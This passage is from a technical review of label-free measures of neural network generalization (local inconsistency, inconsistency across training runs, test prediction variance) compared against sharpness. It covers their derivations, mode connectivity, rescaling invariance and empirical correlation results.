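3. The second-order approximation gives Inc ≈ s²tr(F), where tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues of F.
4. Set s² = ρ²/m, so that a typical run lies at a distance ρ from the center. Inc is then about ρ²tr(F)/m, while LI is about ½ρ²λmax(F).

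The largest eigenvalue is at least the average eigenvalue and at most their sum. The appendix therefore concludes that

½ Inc ≤ LI ≤ (m/2) Inc

The two limits differ by a factor of m, which is 1.5 million for WRN-28-2. If all the eigenvalues of F are 8 and ρ is 0.1, LI is 0.04 and Inc is 0.08. If one eigenvalue is 8 and the rest are zero, Inc falls to about 0.00000005 but LI is still 0.04, so LI alone can't distinguish the two cases.

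The main text gives a much higher lower limit, (m/(2C)) Inc, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of only 10. This lower limit relies on the observation that about C eigenvalues dominate F in trained networks. If those C eigenvalues made up the entire trace, the largest would be at least 1/C of it.

Small eigenvalues can undermine this step because there are so many of them. Suppose ten eigenvalues are 8 and another 1.5 million are 0.0001. The large ones add up to 80 and the small ones to 150, so the largest eigenvalue is only 3.5% of the trace instead of at least 10%. *DOME* also reports a second group of outlying eigenvalues, which brings the total number of outliers to around C², of which C are much larger than the rest.

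The appendix also considers runs that vary more in some directions than in others. The upper limit is then divided by the smallest relative variance, so it becomes useless if the runs hardly vary in some direction. (When the variance is equal in all directions, these limits should match the earlier ones, but they are twice as large because of an inconsistent factor in the derivation.)

The choice s² = ρ²/m is also an assumption. In Johnson and Zhang's experiments without weight averaging, a higher learning rate raised Inc by leaving more noise in the final weights. The model above represents that noise as s², which an evaluator doesn't observe when measuring LI on one trained network with ρ fixed. Ignoring the noise might even help when comparing learning rates, since it made Inc misleading there. But to preserve the link with Inc, the evaluator would have to set ρ according to how far apart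 the runs are, which can't be measured without retraining.

### How far apart are retrained networks?

The argument for the link needs every source of randomness in training, including the initial weights, to leave the runs close to one solution.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights and found that their weight vectors were almost orthogonal. If many such vectors have equal length, their average lies near the origin, and its distance from each solution is about that length. The "central solution" would then be a network with weights close to zero, and ρ would have to equal the length of a trained network's weight vector. In their main supervised experiments on the CIFAR datasets, Kim and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 or 0.5.

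Networks can also end up far apart when they start from the same weights. In an early experiment in *Stuck in a What?* (2016), runs that differed only in the order of the data reached solutions that were all about equally far from one another. The equal distances fit the assumption that runs vary evenly in many directions, but their size contradicts the assumption that runs stay close together.

Another test is to average the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between them. If the second-order approximation held over the whole region, networks along this line would give outputs similar to those at the ends. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports this test for pairs that shared their initial weights but differed in data order and augmentation. For standard networks on CIFAR-10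 and ImageNet, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. The only exception was a small network on MNIST, where error rose by less than one percentage point.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training, with everything else identical, was enough to cause a large rise in loss along the line between the two final networks in weight space. The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares all 1,225 pairs of 50 transformers trained on a number-theory task. Each transformer was about 99% accurate, but the lowest accuracy on the line between two of them averaged 44%, and no pair kept high accuracy along the whole line.

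### Reordering the neurons

Distances between weight vectors can exaggerate how different two networks are. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that the high-loss regions between solutions disappear once the neurons are matched. It cites a conjecture that, apart from such reorderings, all solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds lie in one basin.

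This is a serious defense of the link between LI and Inc. Inc depends only on outputs, so we could reorder the neurons in every retrained network without changing Inc. The link therefore requires the retrained networks to be close together only after reordering.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found that reordering neurons greatly reduced the rise in loss between independently trained networks, but eliminated it only when the networks were wide enough. In narrower networks, the researchers found no reordering that removed the rise, though one might exist. Kwok and colleagues found that reordering didn't reduce the rise at all between networks that had started from nearly identical weights and then diverged, and concluded that these networks had probably learned different functions.

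Two solutions connected by a line of low loss can still be far apart. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) reports that reordering reduces the distance between solutions, but Kwok and colleagues note that the reduction is generally not large. They also point out that networks connected by such a line can still perform differently on individual examples. The argument for the link therefore needs a connected basin in which F stays nearly constant across all the runs.

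Comparing predictions avoids the problem of reordering. Fort and colleagues perturbed trained networks by moving the weights in random directions, switching off random units, or drawing weights from one of two Gaussian distributions fitted to the last part of training. The perturbed networks' predictions stayed close to those of the original and did not overlap with those of networks trained from other initial weights. At a given accuracy, retrained networks' predictions differed more than perturbed networks' did, and this gap was larger on harder datasets with more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues reached the same conclusions using KL divergence instead of class disagreement.

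They did not test worst-case perturbations, which alter the outputs more. LI could also rank training procedures in the same order as Inc even if perturbed and retrained networks make different predictions. Kim and colleagues didn't test this directly, since they compared LI with two measures of sharpness but not with Inc.

The assumption is more plausible when runs share the early part of training. Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, then made two copies and finished training them with different data orders. Error did not rise along the straight line between the two copies' weights if they separated after about 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But the copies share their initial weights and all training before they separated, so the variation between them is only part of the Inc that Johnson and Zhang measured.

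## Can a model be insensitive to weight changes and still generalize badly?

Yes, a model's outputs can stay almost fixed when its weights change slightly and still be wrong. Test prediction variance (TPV), Arpit's measure of how much small random weight changes alter a model's outputs, does not include the model's original error. In Arpit's experiments, lower TPV was associated with lower test loss among networks that fitted their training data closely, but with higher test loss among networks that underfitted.

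### Definition and trace form

Let z(θ, x) be the pre-softmax class scores of a network with weights θ on input x. (In a regression task, z is a single predicted number.) Then

TPV = E[‖z(θ + δ, x) − z(θ, x)‖²]

where the average runs over inputs and over random weight changes δ with mean zero. Local inconsistency is about the worst weight change of a given length, while TPV averages over whatever changes a particular kind of noise produces.

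For small δ, three steps give a simpler form:

1. The scores change by about J(x)δ, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights.
2. The squared length of this change is δᵀJᵀJδ, which equals Tr(JᵀJδδᵀ). The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
3. The weight changes don't depend on which input we look at, so we can average the two factors separately. Let G be the average of JᵀJ over inputs, and C the average of δδᵀ over weight changes.

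The result is

TPV ≈ Tr(GC)

G describes how sensitive the trained model's outputs are to changes in its weights, and C is the covariance of the noise. Suppose a model has two weights and G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. If both weights receive independent noise with variance 0.01, TPV is 1.01. If only the second weight receives noise, with variance 0.02, TPV is 0.02. The model and the total amount of noise are the same, but TPV differs by a factor of about 50. A model therefore has a separate TPV for each kind of noise.

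### The error that TPV leaves out

Suppose a model predicts a single number and y is the correct answer, free of noise. The expected squared error of the perturbed model is

E[(z(θ + δ, x) − y)²] ≈ TPV + E[(z(θ, x) − y)²]

This follows from expanding the square of the perturbed model's error, Jδ + (z − y). The cross term, 2(z − y)Jδ, averages to zero because δ does. Arpit calls the last term, (z − y)², the squared bias, but here it is the squared error of the one trained model, not of the average output of many runs.

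Suppose the model predicts 3, the true value is 5, and the noise moves the prediction to 2.9 or 3.1 with equal probability. The expected squared error is then 4.01. TPV is 0.01 of this and squared bias is the other 4, but only TPV can be measured from unlabeled data.

A constant predictor shows how much the two terms can differ. If a network has at least two layers, no constant offsets, and all its weights set to zero, it gives every class a score of zero on every input. The derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights are also zero, because each weight's effect passes through another layer of zeros. The trace form of TPV is therefore zero, but the network's test error on ten equally common classes is 90%, no better than guessing.

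That network's training error is just as bad, so nobody would deploy it. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives a more troubling example, a network that fits its training data perfectly. Each input is a list of d values, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden neuron for each training example, which responds to no other training example. Wen, Li and Ma prove that no network of this type can fit the data with a lower Hessian trace. For squared loss and a perfect fit, the Hessian trace is proportional to Tr(G) on the training inputs, so training-set TPV under equal noise in every weight is also as low as possible. Yet with n training examples, the network's test error can be 1 − n/2^d, which is almost 100% for n = 100 and d = 30.

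Another network of the same type is equally flat and makes no test errors. If the hidden neurons have no constant offsets, all of the flattest solutions generalize well, given enough data. Whether low sensitivity implies good generalization therefore depends on the architecture, even for a very simple task.

### Training inputs and test inputs give the same value

Arpit found that TPV is nearly the same on training and test inputs, whether the generalization gap is large or small. Comparing TPV on the two sets therefore doesn't reveal the gap the way comparing training and test loss does.

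The theorem behind this result assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, that the noise is independent and equally large in every weight, and that the network is extremely wide. The proof compares the trained network with its own random starting point:

1. Before training, the weights have nothing to do with the data. With enough inputs in each set, the average sensitivity is therefore about the same on both.
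2. In the limit of infinite width, training hardly changes the products JJᵀ on either set, and TPV under this kind of noise depends only on those products.
3. The two values are therefore still close after training.

This argument doesn't use labels, so the size of the gap doesn't matter. But the theorem covers only networks whose sensitivity barely changes during training, and Wen and colleagues' memorizing network isn't one of them. If none of its neurons respond to new inputs, its TPV is zero on those inputs but not on training inputs.

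The case for ordinary networks therefore rests on experiments. Arpit tested 324 synthetic configurations, 108 with noisy labels and 216 with the noise of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The configurations combined three kinds of regression task, inputs with 10 to 50 dimensions, and fully connected networks two to four layers deep. With 1,000 training examples, TPV ranged over more than five orders of magnitude, but its training and test values were mostly within 50% of each other. The two values stayed close even for networks with a single neuron per layer, and also for image classifiers of various widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A 50% margin is small compared with that range, but it could hide the difference between two similar networks.

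The match fails when the training set is very small or the perturbations are large. It failed badly with 10 examples in the synthetic experiments and with a single image on CIFAR-10, where 10 images were mostly enough. In the synthetic experiments, Arpit discarded runs that had moved too far for the first-order approximation to hold. In a separate regression experiment, wider networks had lower test loss. When the added label noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, TPV fell with width on both training and test inputs. At 0.1, it still fell on test inputs but rose on training inputs, so training-set TPV would have ranked the networks in the wrong order.

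TPV is usually about the same on the training and test sets, so the difference between the two values can't reveal the generalization gap. Even a network with a training loss of 0.01 and a test loss of 2 would have about the same TPV on both sets. Any prediction of generalization has to come from comparing the network's TPV with that of other networks. Because the two values usually match, an evaluator can measure TPV on the training inputs without collecting new ones.

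Some related measures estimate the generalization gap, but they use labels. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) argues that the Hessian alone can't estimate the gap and recommends Takeuchi's information criterion, which combines the inverse Hessian with the covariance of the loss gradients. Computing those gradients requires the training labels. According to *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026), the criterion expresses the gap well for networks close to the very wide limit that Arpit's theorem assumes.

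### Label noise, SGD noise and rounding

Arpit derives TPV for three common sources of noise, each of which gives a different C.

| Source | What changes the weights | Approximate TPV |
|---|---|---|
| SGD noise | Random batches keep the weights moving around a minimum | (ηr²/2b) × Tr(H) |
| Rounding | The computer stores each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ | (Δ²/12) × Tr(H) |
| Label noise | The network adjusts to slightly wrong training targets | σ² × Σ Bᵢ/sᵢ² |

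Here H is the Hessian of the training loss, η the learning rate, b the batch size, r² the variance of the remaining training errors, and σ² the variance of the label noise. The first two formulas assume squared loss and small remaining errors. In both, sharper solutions have higher TPV.

In the third formula, each direction i in weight space has a singular value sᵢ, which measures how strongly movement in that direction changes the training outputs, and a value Bᵢ, which measures its average squared effect on the test outputs. If sᵢ is small, the weights must move far to fit the noise in that direction. If Bᵢ is also large, this movement disrupts the test predictions.

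The rounding formula treats the rounding errors as independent, but their effect on a network also depends on what the network has learned. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a large language model, to four bits, and did the same to an untrained copy with random weights. The rounded weights were about equally close to the originals in both models, but the untrained model was more sensitive to the rounding: by the last layer, the relative error in its internal state was 6.7 times as large. In the trained model, the error that each layer added tended to oppose the error it inherited from earlier layers.

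For large networks, the label-noise formula is impractical to compute. Arpit's attempts on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 2,000 to 4,000 images almost never converged. The practical method approximates it by fine-tuning:

1. Record the trained network's scores on the training inputs.
2. Add random noise to these scores, typically with a standard deviation of a tenth of their average size.
3. Starting from the trained weights, fine-tune a copy for a few epochs (passes through the data) to match the noisy scores.
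4. Compute the mean squared difference between the copy's scores and the original ones.
5. Repeat with new noise and average the results.

No step uses the correct labels, but the amount of fine-tuning matters. If every copy fits the noisy targets exactly, training-set TPV equals σ² for every network and can't be used to compare them. If the copies fail to learn the noise at all, TPV is too low. Arpit reports that fitting the noisy scores was extremely difficult in preliminary ImageNet experiments, so the settings had to be chosen carefully.

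Classical statistics has the same problem with exact fits. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) describes a theorem by Efron that links sensitivity to labels with a kind of generalization gap, the squared error on fresh labels for the same training inputs minus the training error. On average, this gap equals 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each label and the model's prediction for it. If a model fits every label exactly, each covariance equals the noise variance, so the expected gap is the same whether the model behaves sensibly or wildly between the training inputs. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) extended Efron's result to neural classifiers, measuring how their outputs changed when the training data changed.

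Changing the source of the noise can even reverse a ranking of networks by sensitivity. Arpit trained a four-layer network on a synthetic regression task with seven strengths of weight decay, to see which version's outputs on test inputs would change least after fine-tuning on noisy labels. Label-noise TPV on the training inputs ranked the seven almost perfectly. Sharpness, measured as Tr(G), had a strong negative correlation with the correct ranking, and the least sharp network was the most sensitive to label noise.

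Tr(G) depends mainly on the largest singular values, while the label-noise formula depends mainly on the smallest. Suppose one network has squared singular values of 100 and 10, another has 50 and 1, and every Bᵢ is 1. The sums are 110 and 51, so the first network is sharper. But the sums of the reciprocals are 0.11 and 1.02, so the second is about nine times as sensitive to label noise. (Brief fine-tuning hardly moves the weights in directions with small singular values, so the practical estimate probably gives them less influence than the formula does.)

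In this experiment, label-noise TPV on training inputs predicted label-noise TPV on test inputs, so the result mainly confirms that the two match. It doesn't show that TPV predicts test error. The failure of sharpness as a predictor is more informative, and it fits with other evidence about weight decay. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that weight decay and other regularizers often lead to sharper solutions, which can generalize better.

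### The U-shaped relation with test loss

To test whether TPV predicts test loss, Arpit trained fully connected networks of several widths on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied one regularizer at a time. Label-noise TPV and test loss were both high without regularization, and both fell as dropout or label smoothing (training toward less certain labels) became stronger. Beyond a certain strength, the networks began to underfit, and test loss rose while TPV kept falling. Test loss plotted against TPV therefore forms a U. Weight decay produced only the initial fall in both, because even the strongest setting left training loss low.

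A low TPV can therefore mean that a network is well regularized or that it has learned too little. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by training loss, which requires no test labels. But Arpit gives no general threshold for how low the training loss must be.

The size of the scores may explain part of the relation. In these experiments the added noise was proportional to the average score, and the formula for TPV doesn't divide by that scale. If two networks absorb the same fraction of the noise but one has scores twice as large, its TPV is four times as high. Doubling all the scores doesn't change any predicted class, but it increases the cross-entropy of confident mistakes. Label smoothing discourages large scores, so it could lower both TPV and test loss by reducing overconfidence. Comparing TPV with accuracy is a better test, since rescaling the scores doesn't change accuracy.

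One such comparison follows a single ResNet-18 through 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, with 30% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. TPV rose until about epoch 125 and then fell. Before the peak, TPV was a poor guide to validation accuracy, which first rose and then dipped as the network began to fit the wrong labels. After the peak, training accuracy had leveled off, and validation accuracy rose as TPV fell. The learning rate was also falling toward zero during this phase, which could have affected both TPV and validation accuracy. An evaluator can find the peak from training inputs alone, but only after it has passed.

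Arpit repeated the experiment with the language model BERT-Small on two text classification tasks with 20% of the labels wrong. TPV again peaked at about the time the network finished fitting its training labels, after roughly 22 epochs on one task and 30 on the other. But as TPV then fell, validation accuracy stayed roughly level rather than improving further.

During pretraining, language models often become more sensitive as they perform better. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens (pieces of text) and added random noise to their weights. Models trained on more text predicted new text better but were harmed more by noise of a fixed size, so the least sensitive model was also the worst. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training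 Quantization Robustness*, saw a similar pattern with rounding in models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the learning rate fell near the end of training, validation loss improved but the damage from rounding rose sharply. They attribute this more to the learning rate than to the amount of training data. Both groups measured the increase in loss instead of TPV, so their results are only indirect evidence about TPV. The results resemble the underfitting side of the U, where further learning raises sensitivity and lowers test loss.

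### Choosing between models

Arpit also tested TPV as a way to choose between models without test labels. For the first test, Arpit trained ResNets of four widths on CIFAR-10 with five combinations of weight decay, dropout and label smoothing. At every width, choosing by training-set TPV led to the same moderate combination, which also had the lowest test loss. The two combinations with little or no regularization had the highest TPV and much higher test loss.

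The second test compared seven pretrained ImageNet networks with different architectures, using 10,000 training images and five draws of noise. Networks with lower TPV were usually more accurate on validation images, but not always. With only seven networks, this is weak evidence that TPV can rank architectures.

For the third test, Arpit fine-tuned four of these architectures on Oxford-IIIT Pets, which contains photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, after making 10% of the training labels wrong. Each architecture had five training recipes, and within each architecture, recipes with lower TPV consistently had higher validation accuracy. Across architectures the correlation was weaker, and networks with similar TPV could differ in accuracy. Arpit doesn't explain this variation. Some of it may come from differences in how easily each architecture fits the noisy labels, since all of them used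 the same fine-tuning settings.

Arpit used a variant of the Adam optimizer to bring every network in the Pets test to a training loss of 0.10 or less. In preliminary experiments with SGD, the networks memorized fewer of the wrong labels, training loss stayed much higher, and TPV correlated poorly with test loss. Arpit notes that SGD usually generalizes better than Adam on image tasks, especially with noisy labels. Limiting the comparison to networks with low training loss could therefore exclude the ones that generalize best.

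## Do these measures predict the gap better than sharpness does?

Inconsistency between training runs (Inc) predicted the generalization gap much better than sharpness in most of Johnson and Zhang's comparisons. The evidence for local inconsistency (LI), which needs only one trained model, is weaker. LI did about as well as sharpness on a small network and better on a larger one, but it still put almost a third of the pairs in the larger network's comparison in the wrong order. Like sharpness, LI also has the well-known defect that rescaling a network's weights can change its value without changing any prediction. Penalizing Inc or LI during training lowers test error, but that doesn't show that either measure is reliable for comparing models.

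### Measures of sharpness

The comparisons use three measures of how the training loss L behaves near the trained weights θ. H is the Hessian of L, and F is the Fisher information matrix.

| Measure | What it describes | Closest label-free measure |
|---|---|---|
| λmax(H) | Curvature of the loss in the steepest direction | LI, which is about ½ρ²λmax(F) |
| Tr(H) | Sum of the curvatures in all directions | Test prediction variance (TPV) with equal noise in every weight |
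| Worst-case loss rise | Largest L(θ + δ) − L(θ) for a weight change δ of length at most ρ | LI, which uses the change in outputs instead of loss |

All three depend on the loss, so they require labels, but an evaluator can compute sharpness from the training labels without collecting new ones. The label-free measures have the clearest advantage when labels are scarce and unlabeled inputs are plentiful.

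The worst-case loss rise depends on the loss gradient as well as curvature, whereas LI has no first-order term. At an exact minimum where λmax(H) is 8, a weight change of length 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.04. If training stops while the gradient still has a length of 1, a change of the same length along the gradient raises the loss by about 0.1, not counting the effect of curvature.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method designed to keep the worst-case rise in loss small. At each update, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. Each update therefore takes two gradient computations instead of one.

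### Ten comparisons between Inc and sharpness

Johnson and Zhang compared Inc with λmax(H) and with 1-sharpness, a version of the worst-case rise that perturbs the weights separately for each training example. They tested ten combinations of dataset, network and type of training. Eight used images, including Food101 (photographs of dishes) and datasets of dog breeds and car models. The other two used pairs of sentences, from MNLI and QNLI.

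Within each case, they varied only the training objective, using the standard loss, a penalty on inconsistency, SAM, or both the penalty and SAM. In some cases they also tried two values of SAM's ρ. They trained four models with each procedure and calculated Inc for each model as its average KL divergence from other runs of the same procedure. The gap was test loss minus training loss.

Each measure was tested by fitting a straight line to all but one of the models in a case, using the line to predict the remaining model's gap, and repeating this for every model. The gaps were first rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A prediction error of 0 is perfect, and an error near 1 is very poor.

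| Case | Inc | 1-sharpness | λmax(H) | 1-sharpness, held-out labels | λmax(H), held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Food101, vision transformer | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Food101, MLP-Mixer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-2 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
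| Dogs, EfficientNet | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Cars, EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Food101, ResNet-18 with a teacher | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Inc had the lowest error in all ten cases when Johnson and Zhang calculated sharpness from the training loss. But this comparison favored Inc, because they measured it on inputs outside the training set. They therefore recalculated sharpness on held-out examples, using their labels as well as their inputs. This improved 1-sharpness in nine cases and λmax(H) in seven. At least one of the two sharpness measures then beat Inc on CIFAR-10 and Cars, and 1-sharpness nearly matched it for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

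Access to extra inputs therefore explains some of Inc's advantage, but not most of it. An evaluator with labeled held-out data wouldn't need either measure, because they could subtract the training loss from the held-out loss. The comparison also favors Inc by giving it more computation, since it used several complete training runs per procedure and sharpness needs only one.

The number of models is also small, at 208 across the ten cases, or about 20 per case, from only four or six training procedures in each. When Johnson and Zhang left out one model, three others from the same procedure stayed in the fit. The test therefore mostly measures whether a handful of clusters lie close to a line. A good fit in one case could easily be luck, but similar results in ten cases are harder to explain that way.

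Two of the four objectives directly penalize inconsistency, so the result may not carry over to networks that differ in other ways. Johnson and Zhang's experiments with varied learning rates, training lengths and other settings are somewhat reassuring, although they didn't include sharpness. Among ImageNet networks with little noise in their final weights, Kendall's τ with the gap was 0.92 for Inc, 0.65 for the disagreement rate and 0.38 for a rule of thumb based only on the training settings.

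Ranking the same ImageNet networks by Inc ordered 96% of pairs correctly by generalization gap, but only 45% by test error (τ = −0.10). Inc is therefore no better than random selection for choosing the most accurate ImageNet classifier.

### LI against the Hessian

Kim and colleagues compared LI with λmax(H) and Tr(H) on CIFAR-10, estimating all three on 5,000 held-out images. They defined the gap as test error minus training error, so their results aren't directly comparable with Johnson and Zhang's.

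Their first network had six convolutional layers. They varied its learning rate, batch size and weight decay, used no data augmentation and trained it until it converged. The second was the larger WRN-28-2, for which they also varied augmentation, the learning-rate schedule and the length of training. The table gives τ between each measure and the gap, and the share of correctly ordered pairs that τ implies.

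| Measure | τ, six-layer network | Pairs in order | τ, WRN-28-2 | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LI | 0.51 | 76% | 0.37 | 68% |
| Tr(H) | 0.54 | 77% | −0.04 | 48% |
| λmax(H) | 0.52 | 76% | −0.12 | 44% |

On the small network, LI and the two Hessian measures predicted the gap nearly equally well. On WRN-28-2, the Hessian measures correlated positively with the gap among networks with the same combination of weight decay and augmentation, but not across all networks. LI's correlation was weaker than on the small network but remained positive.

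A τ of 0.37 means that if two of the WRN-28-2 networks are picked at random, the one with lower LI will have the smaller gap about 68% of the time. That is better than chance but too unreliable for an important choice between two models. LI could still help to discard the worst of many candidates if the pairs it ranks wrongly mostly have similar gaps. Kendall's τ can't show whether they do, because it counts every wrongly ranked pair equally.

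It's also unclear whether LI adds anything to what the developer already knows. Data augmentation usually reduces the gap, and the developer knows which networks were trained with it. Johnson and Zhang's rule of thumb, which uses only training settings like this, reached about the same τ on ImageNet as LI did here. Kim and colleagues didn't report comparing LI with such a rule on their own networks.

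### The same function with different sharpness

A more basic objection to sharpness is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have very different sharpness (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*).

Consider a model with two weights, f(x) = a·b·x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x. The derivative of the output is bx with respect to a, and ax with respect to b, so the model's squared sensitivity to its weights is

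(bx)² + (ax)² = (a² + b²)x²

This is 2x² for the first pair of weights and 100.01x² for the second. With squared loss and a perfect fit, Tr(H) is proportional to the average of this quantity over the training inputs, so the second version is about 50 times as sharp. Yet both versions make the same prediction for every input and have the same generalization gap.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network that uses it, you can therefore multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and divide those in the next layer by α without changing the outputs. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, such a rescaling can make λmax(H) and Tr(H) arbitrarily large.

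The worst-case loss rise has the same problem. One can shrink the first layer until its weight vector has length ρ and enlarge the second to compensate. A weight change of length ρ can then set the whole first layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. So any network that generalizes well has an equally good version that looks very sharp.

LI has this defect too, because F contains the same derivatives. Suppose the difference between the scores of two classes is abx, where a and b are weights. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same difference, so at x = 1 both models give the first class a probability of 73%. But with ρ = 0.1, LI is about 0.002 nats for the first pair of weights and about 0.1 nats for the second. TPV with equal noise in every weight is also fifty times larger for the second pair. Arpit's label-noise formula gives the same result for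 both pairs in this example, because it divides sensitivity on test inputs by sensitivity on training inputs, and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor.

Retraining measures don't have this defect. The disagreement rate and Inc depend only on outputs, so rescaling any of the trained networks leaves both unchanged. (Rescaling the weights before training could change them, because the scale affects the gradient steps. But the networks would then really make different predictions.)

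The objection matters in practice, even though nobody deliberately rescales networks before comparing them, because ordinary training settings also affect the scale of the weights. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each internal feature to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer has no effect on the outputs, but it divides the curvature with respect to those weights by four. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it can make a network look sharper even when it improves generalization. This may be partly why λmax(H) and Tr(H) failed across the WRN-28-2 networks, which differed in weight decay.

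It can't explain why LI did better on them. Kim and colleagues suggest that LI is more robust to differences in scale because it uses outputs instead of loss. But for small weight changes, rescaling affects F the same way it affects the Hessian at a minimum of the loss. Another possible explanation is the label-dependent residual in H, which can be large on held-out images that the network gets wrong, but they didn't test this.

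### Measures that ignore rescaling

One remedy is to limit each weight's change relative to the weight's own size. In the two-weight model, changing a by a fraction u and b by a fraction v changes the output by about (u + v)abx, which is the same for (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Researchers call the resulting measure adaptive sharpness.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether this remedy makes sharpness a good predictor. They found that it mostly does not:

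- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, adaptive sharpness had a correlation with test error that was close to zero or negative.
- For 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.
- For ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the correlation was strong within groups that shared the same augmentation settings. Across groups it was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another.
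- For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, even the correlations within groups were not strongly positive, and the overall correlation for one version was −0.68.

The CIFAR-10 results are the most relevant to the generalization gap because Andriushchenko and colleagues included only CIFAR-10 networks with at most 1% training error, so test error and the gap were nearly the same. The ImageNet networks may not have fit their training data as closely, so a weak correlation between sharpness and test error in those networks does not establish how well sharpness correlates with the gap.

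On CIFAR-10, higher learning rates led to solutions with lower adaptive sharpness, whether or not they improved generalization. A study that mostly varies settings related to the learning rate could therefore find a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization that disappears when other settings vary.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple model to show why there may be no single measure that works everywhere. The model has many input features, and each feature's coefficient is the product of two weights, as in a·b·x. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. A low sum is a good sign of generalization when only a few features matter, but a low maximum is a better sign when many features matter about equally.

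In an experiment with 200 such models, 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Average-case adaptive sharpness ranked the models well, with a τ of about 0.8, but it could rank them in the opposite order from worst-case sharpness. TPV and LI differ in the same way, so which one better predicts the gap could also depend on the data.

Other researchers have proposed different ways to remove the dependence on scale. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces a measure that is unaffected by layer rescaling, but describes this property as necessary but not sufficient for a correlation with generalization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix to define distance in weight space, so that a weight change counts as large only if it changes the outputs a lot. LI uses the Fisher matrix to measure the change in outputs but ordinary distance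 to limit the weight change, so it isn't invariant to rescaling. Switching LI to Fisher distance wouldn't help, because the limit would then fix the size of the output change in advance and every model would get the same value.

Like rescaling, adding the same number to every class score leaves softmax probabilities unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that a corresponding shift in the last layer's weights can make one measure of flatness grow without limit, and proposes using the lowest value that any such shift can produce. LI doesn't need this correction, because the shift doesn't change the distances between the weights. TPV does change under this shift in networks with hidden layers, because Arpit computes it from the class scores rather than the probabilities.

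Another approach is to combine sharpness with a measure of the size of the network's weights. Halving the weights before a normalization layer quadruples the curvature but divides their squared length by four, so the product stays the same. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that simple rescalings often reduce one of the two quantities while increasing the other.

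Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested sixteen combinations of a sharpness measure and a complexity measure without choosing a formula to merge the two. They compared only pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. Suitable combinations worked well in many settings, but some settings remained poorly explained. The count leaves out every pair in which the two measures conflict, so even a count of zero wouldn't give a complete ranking of the networks.

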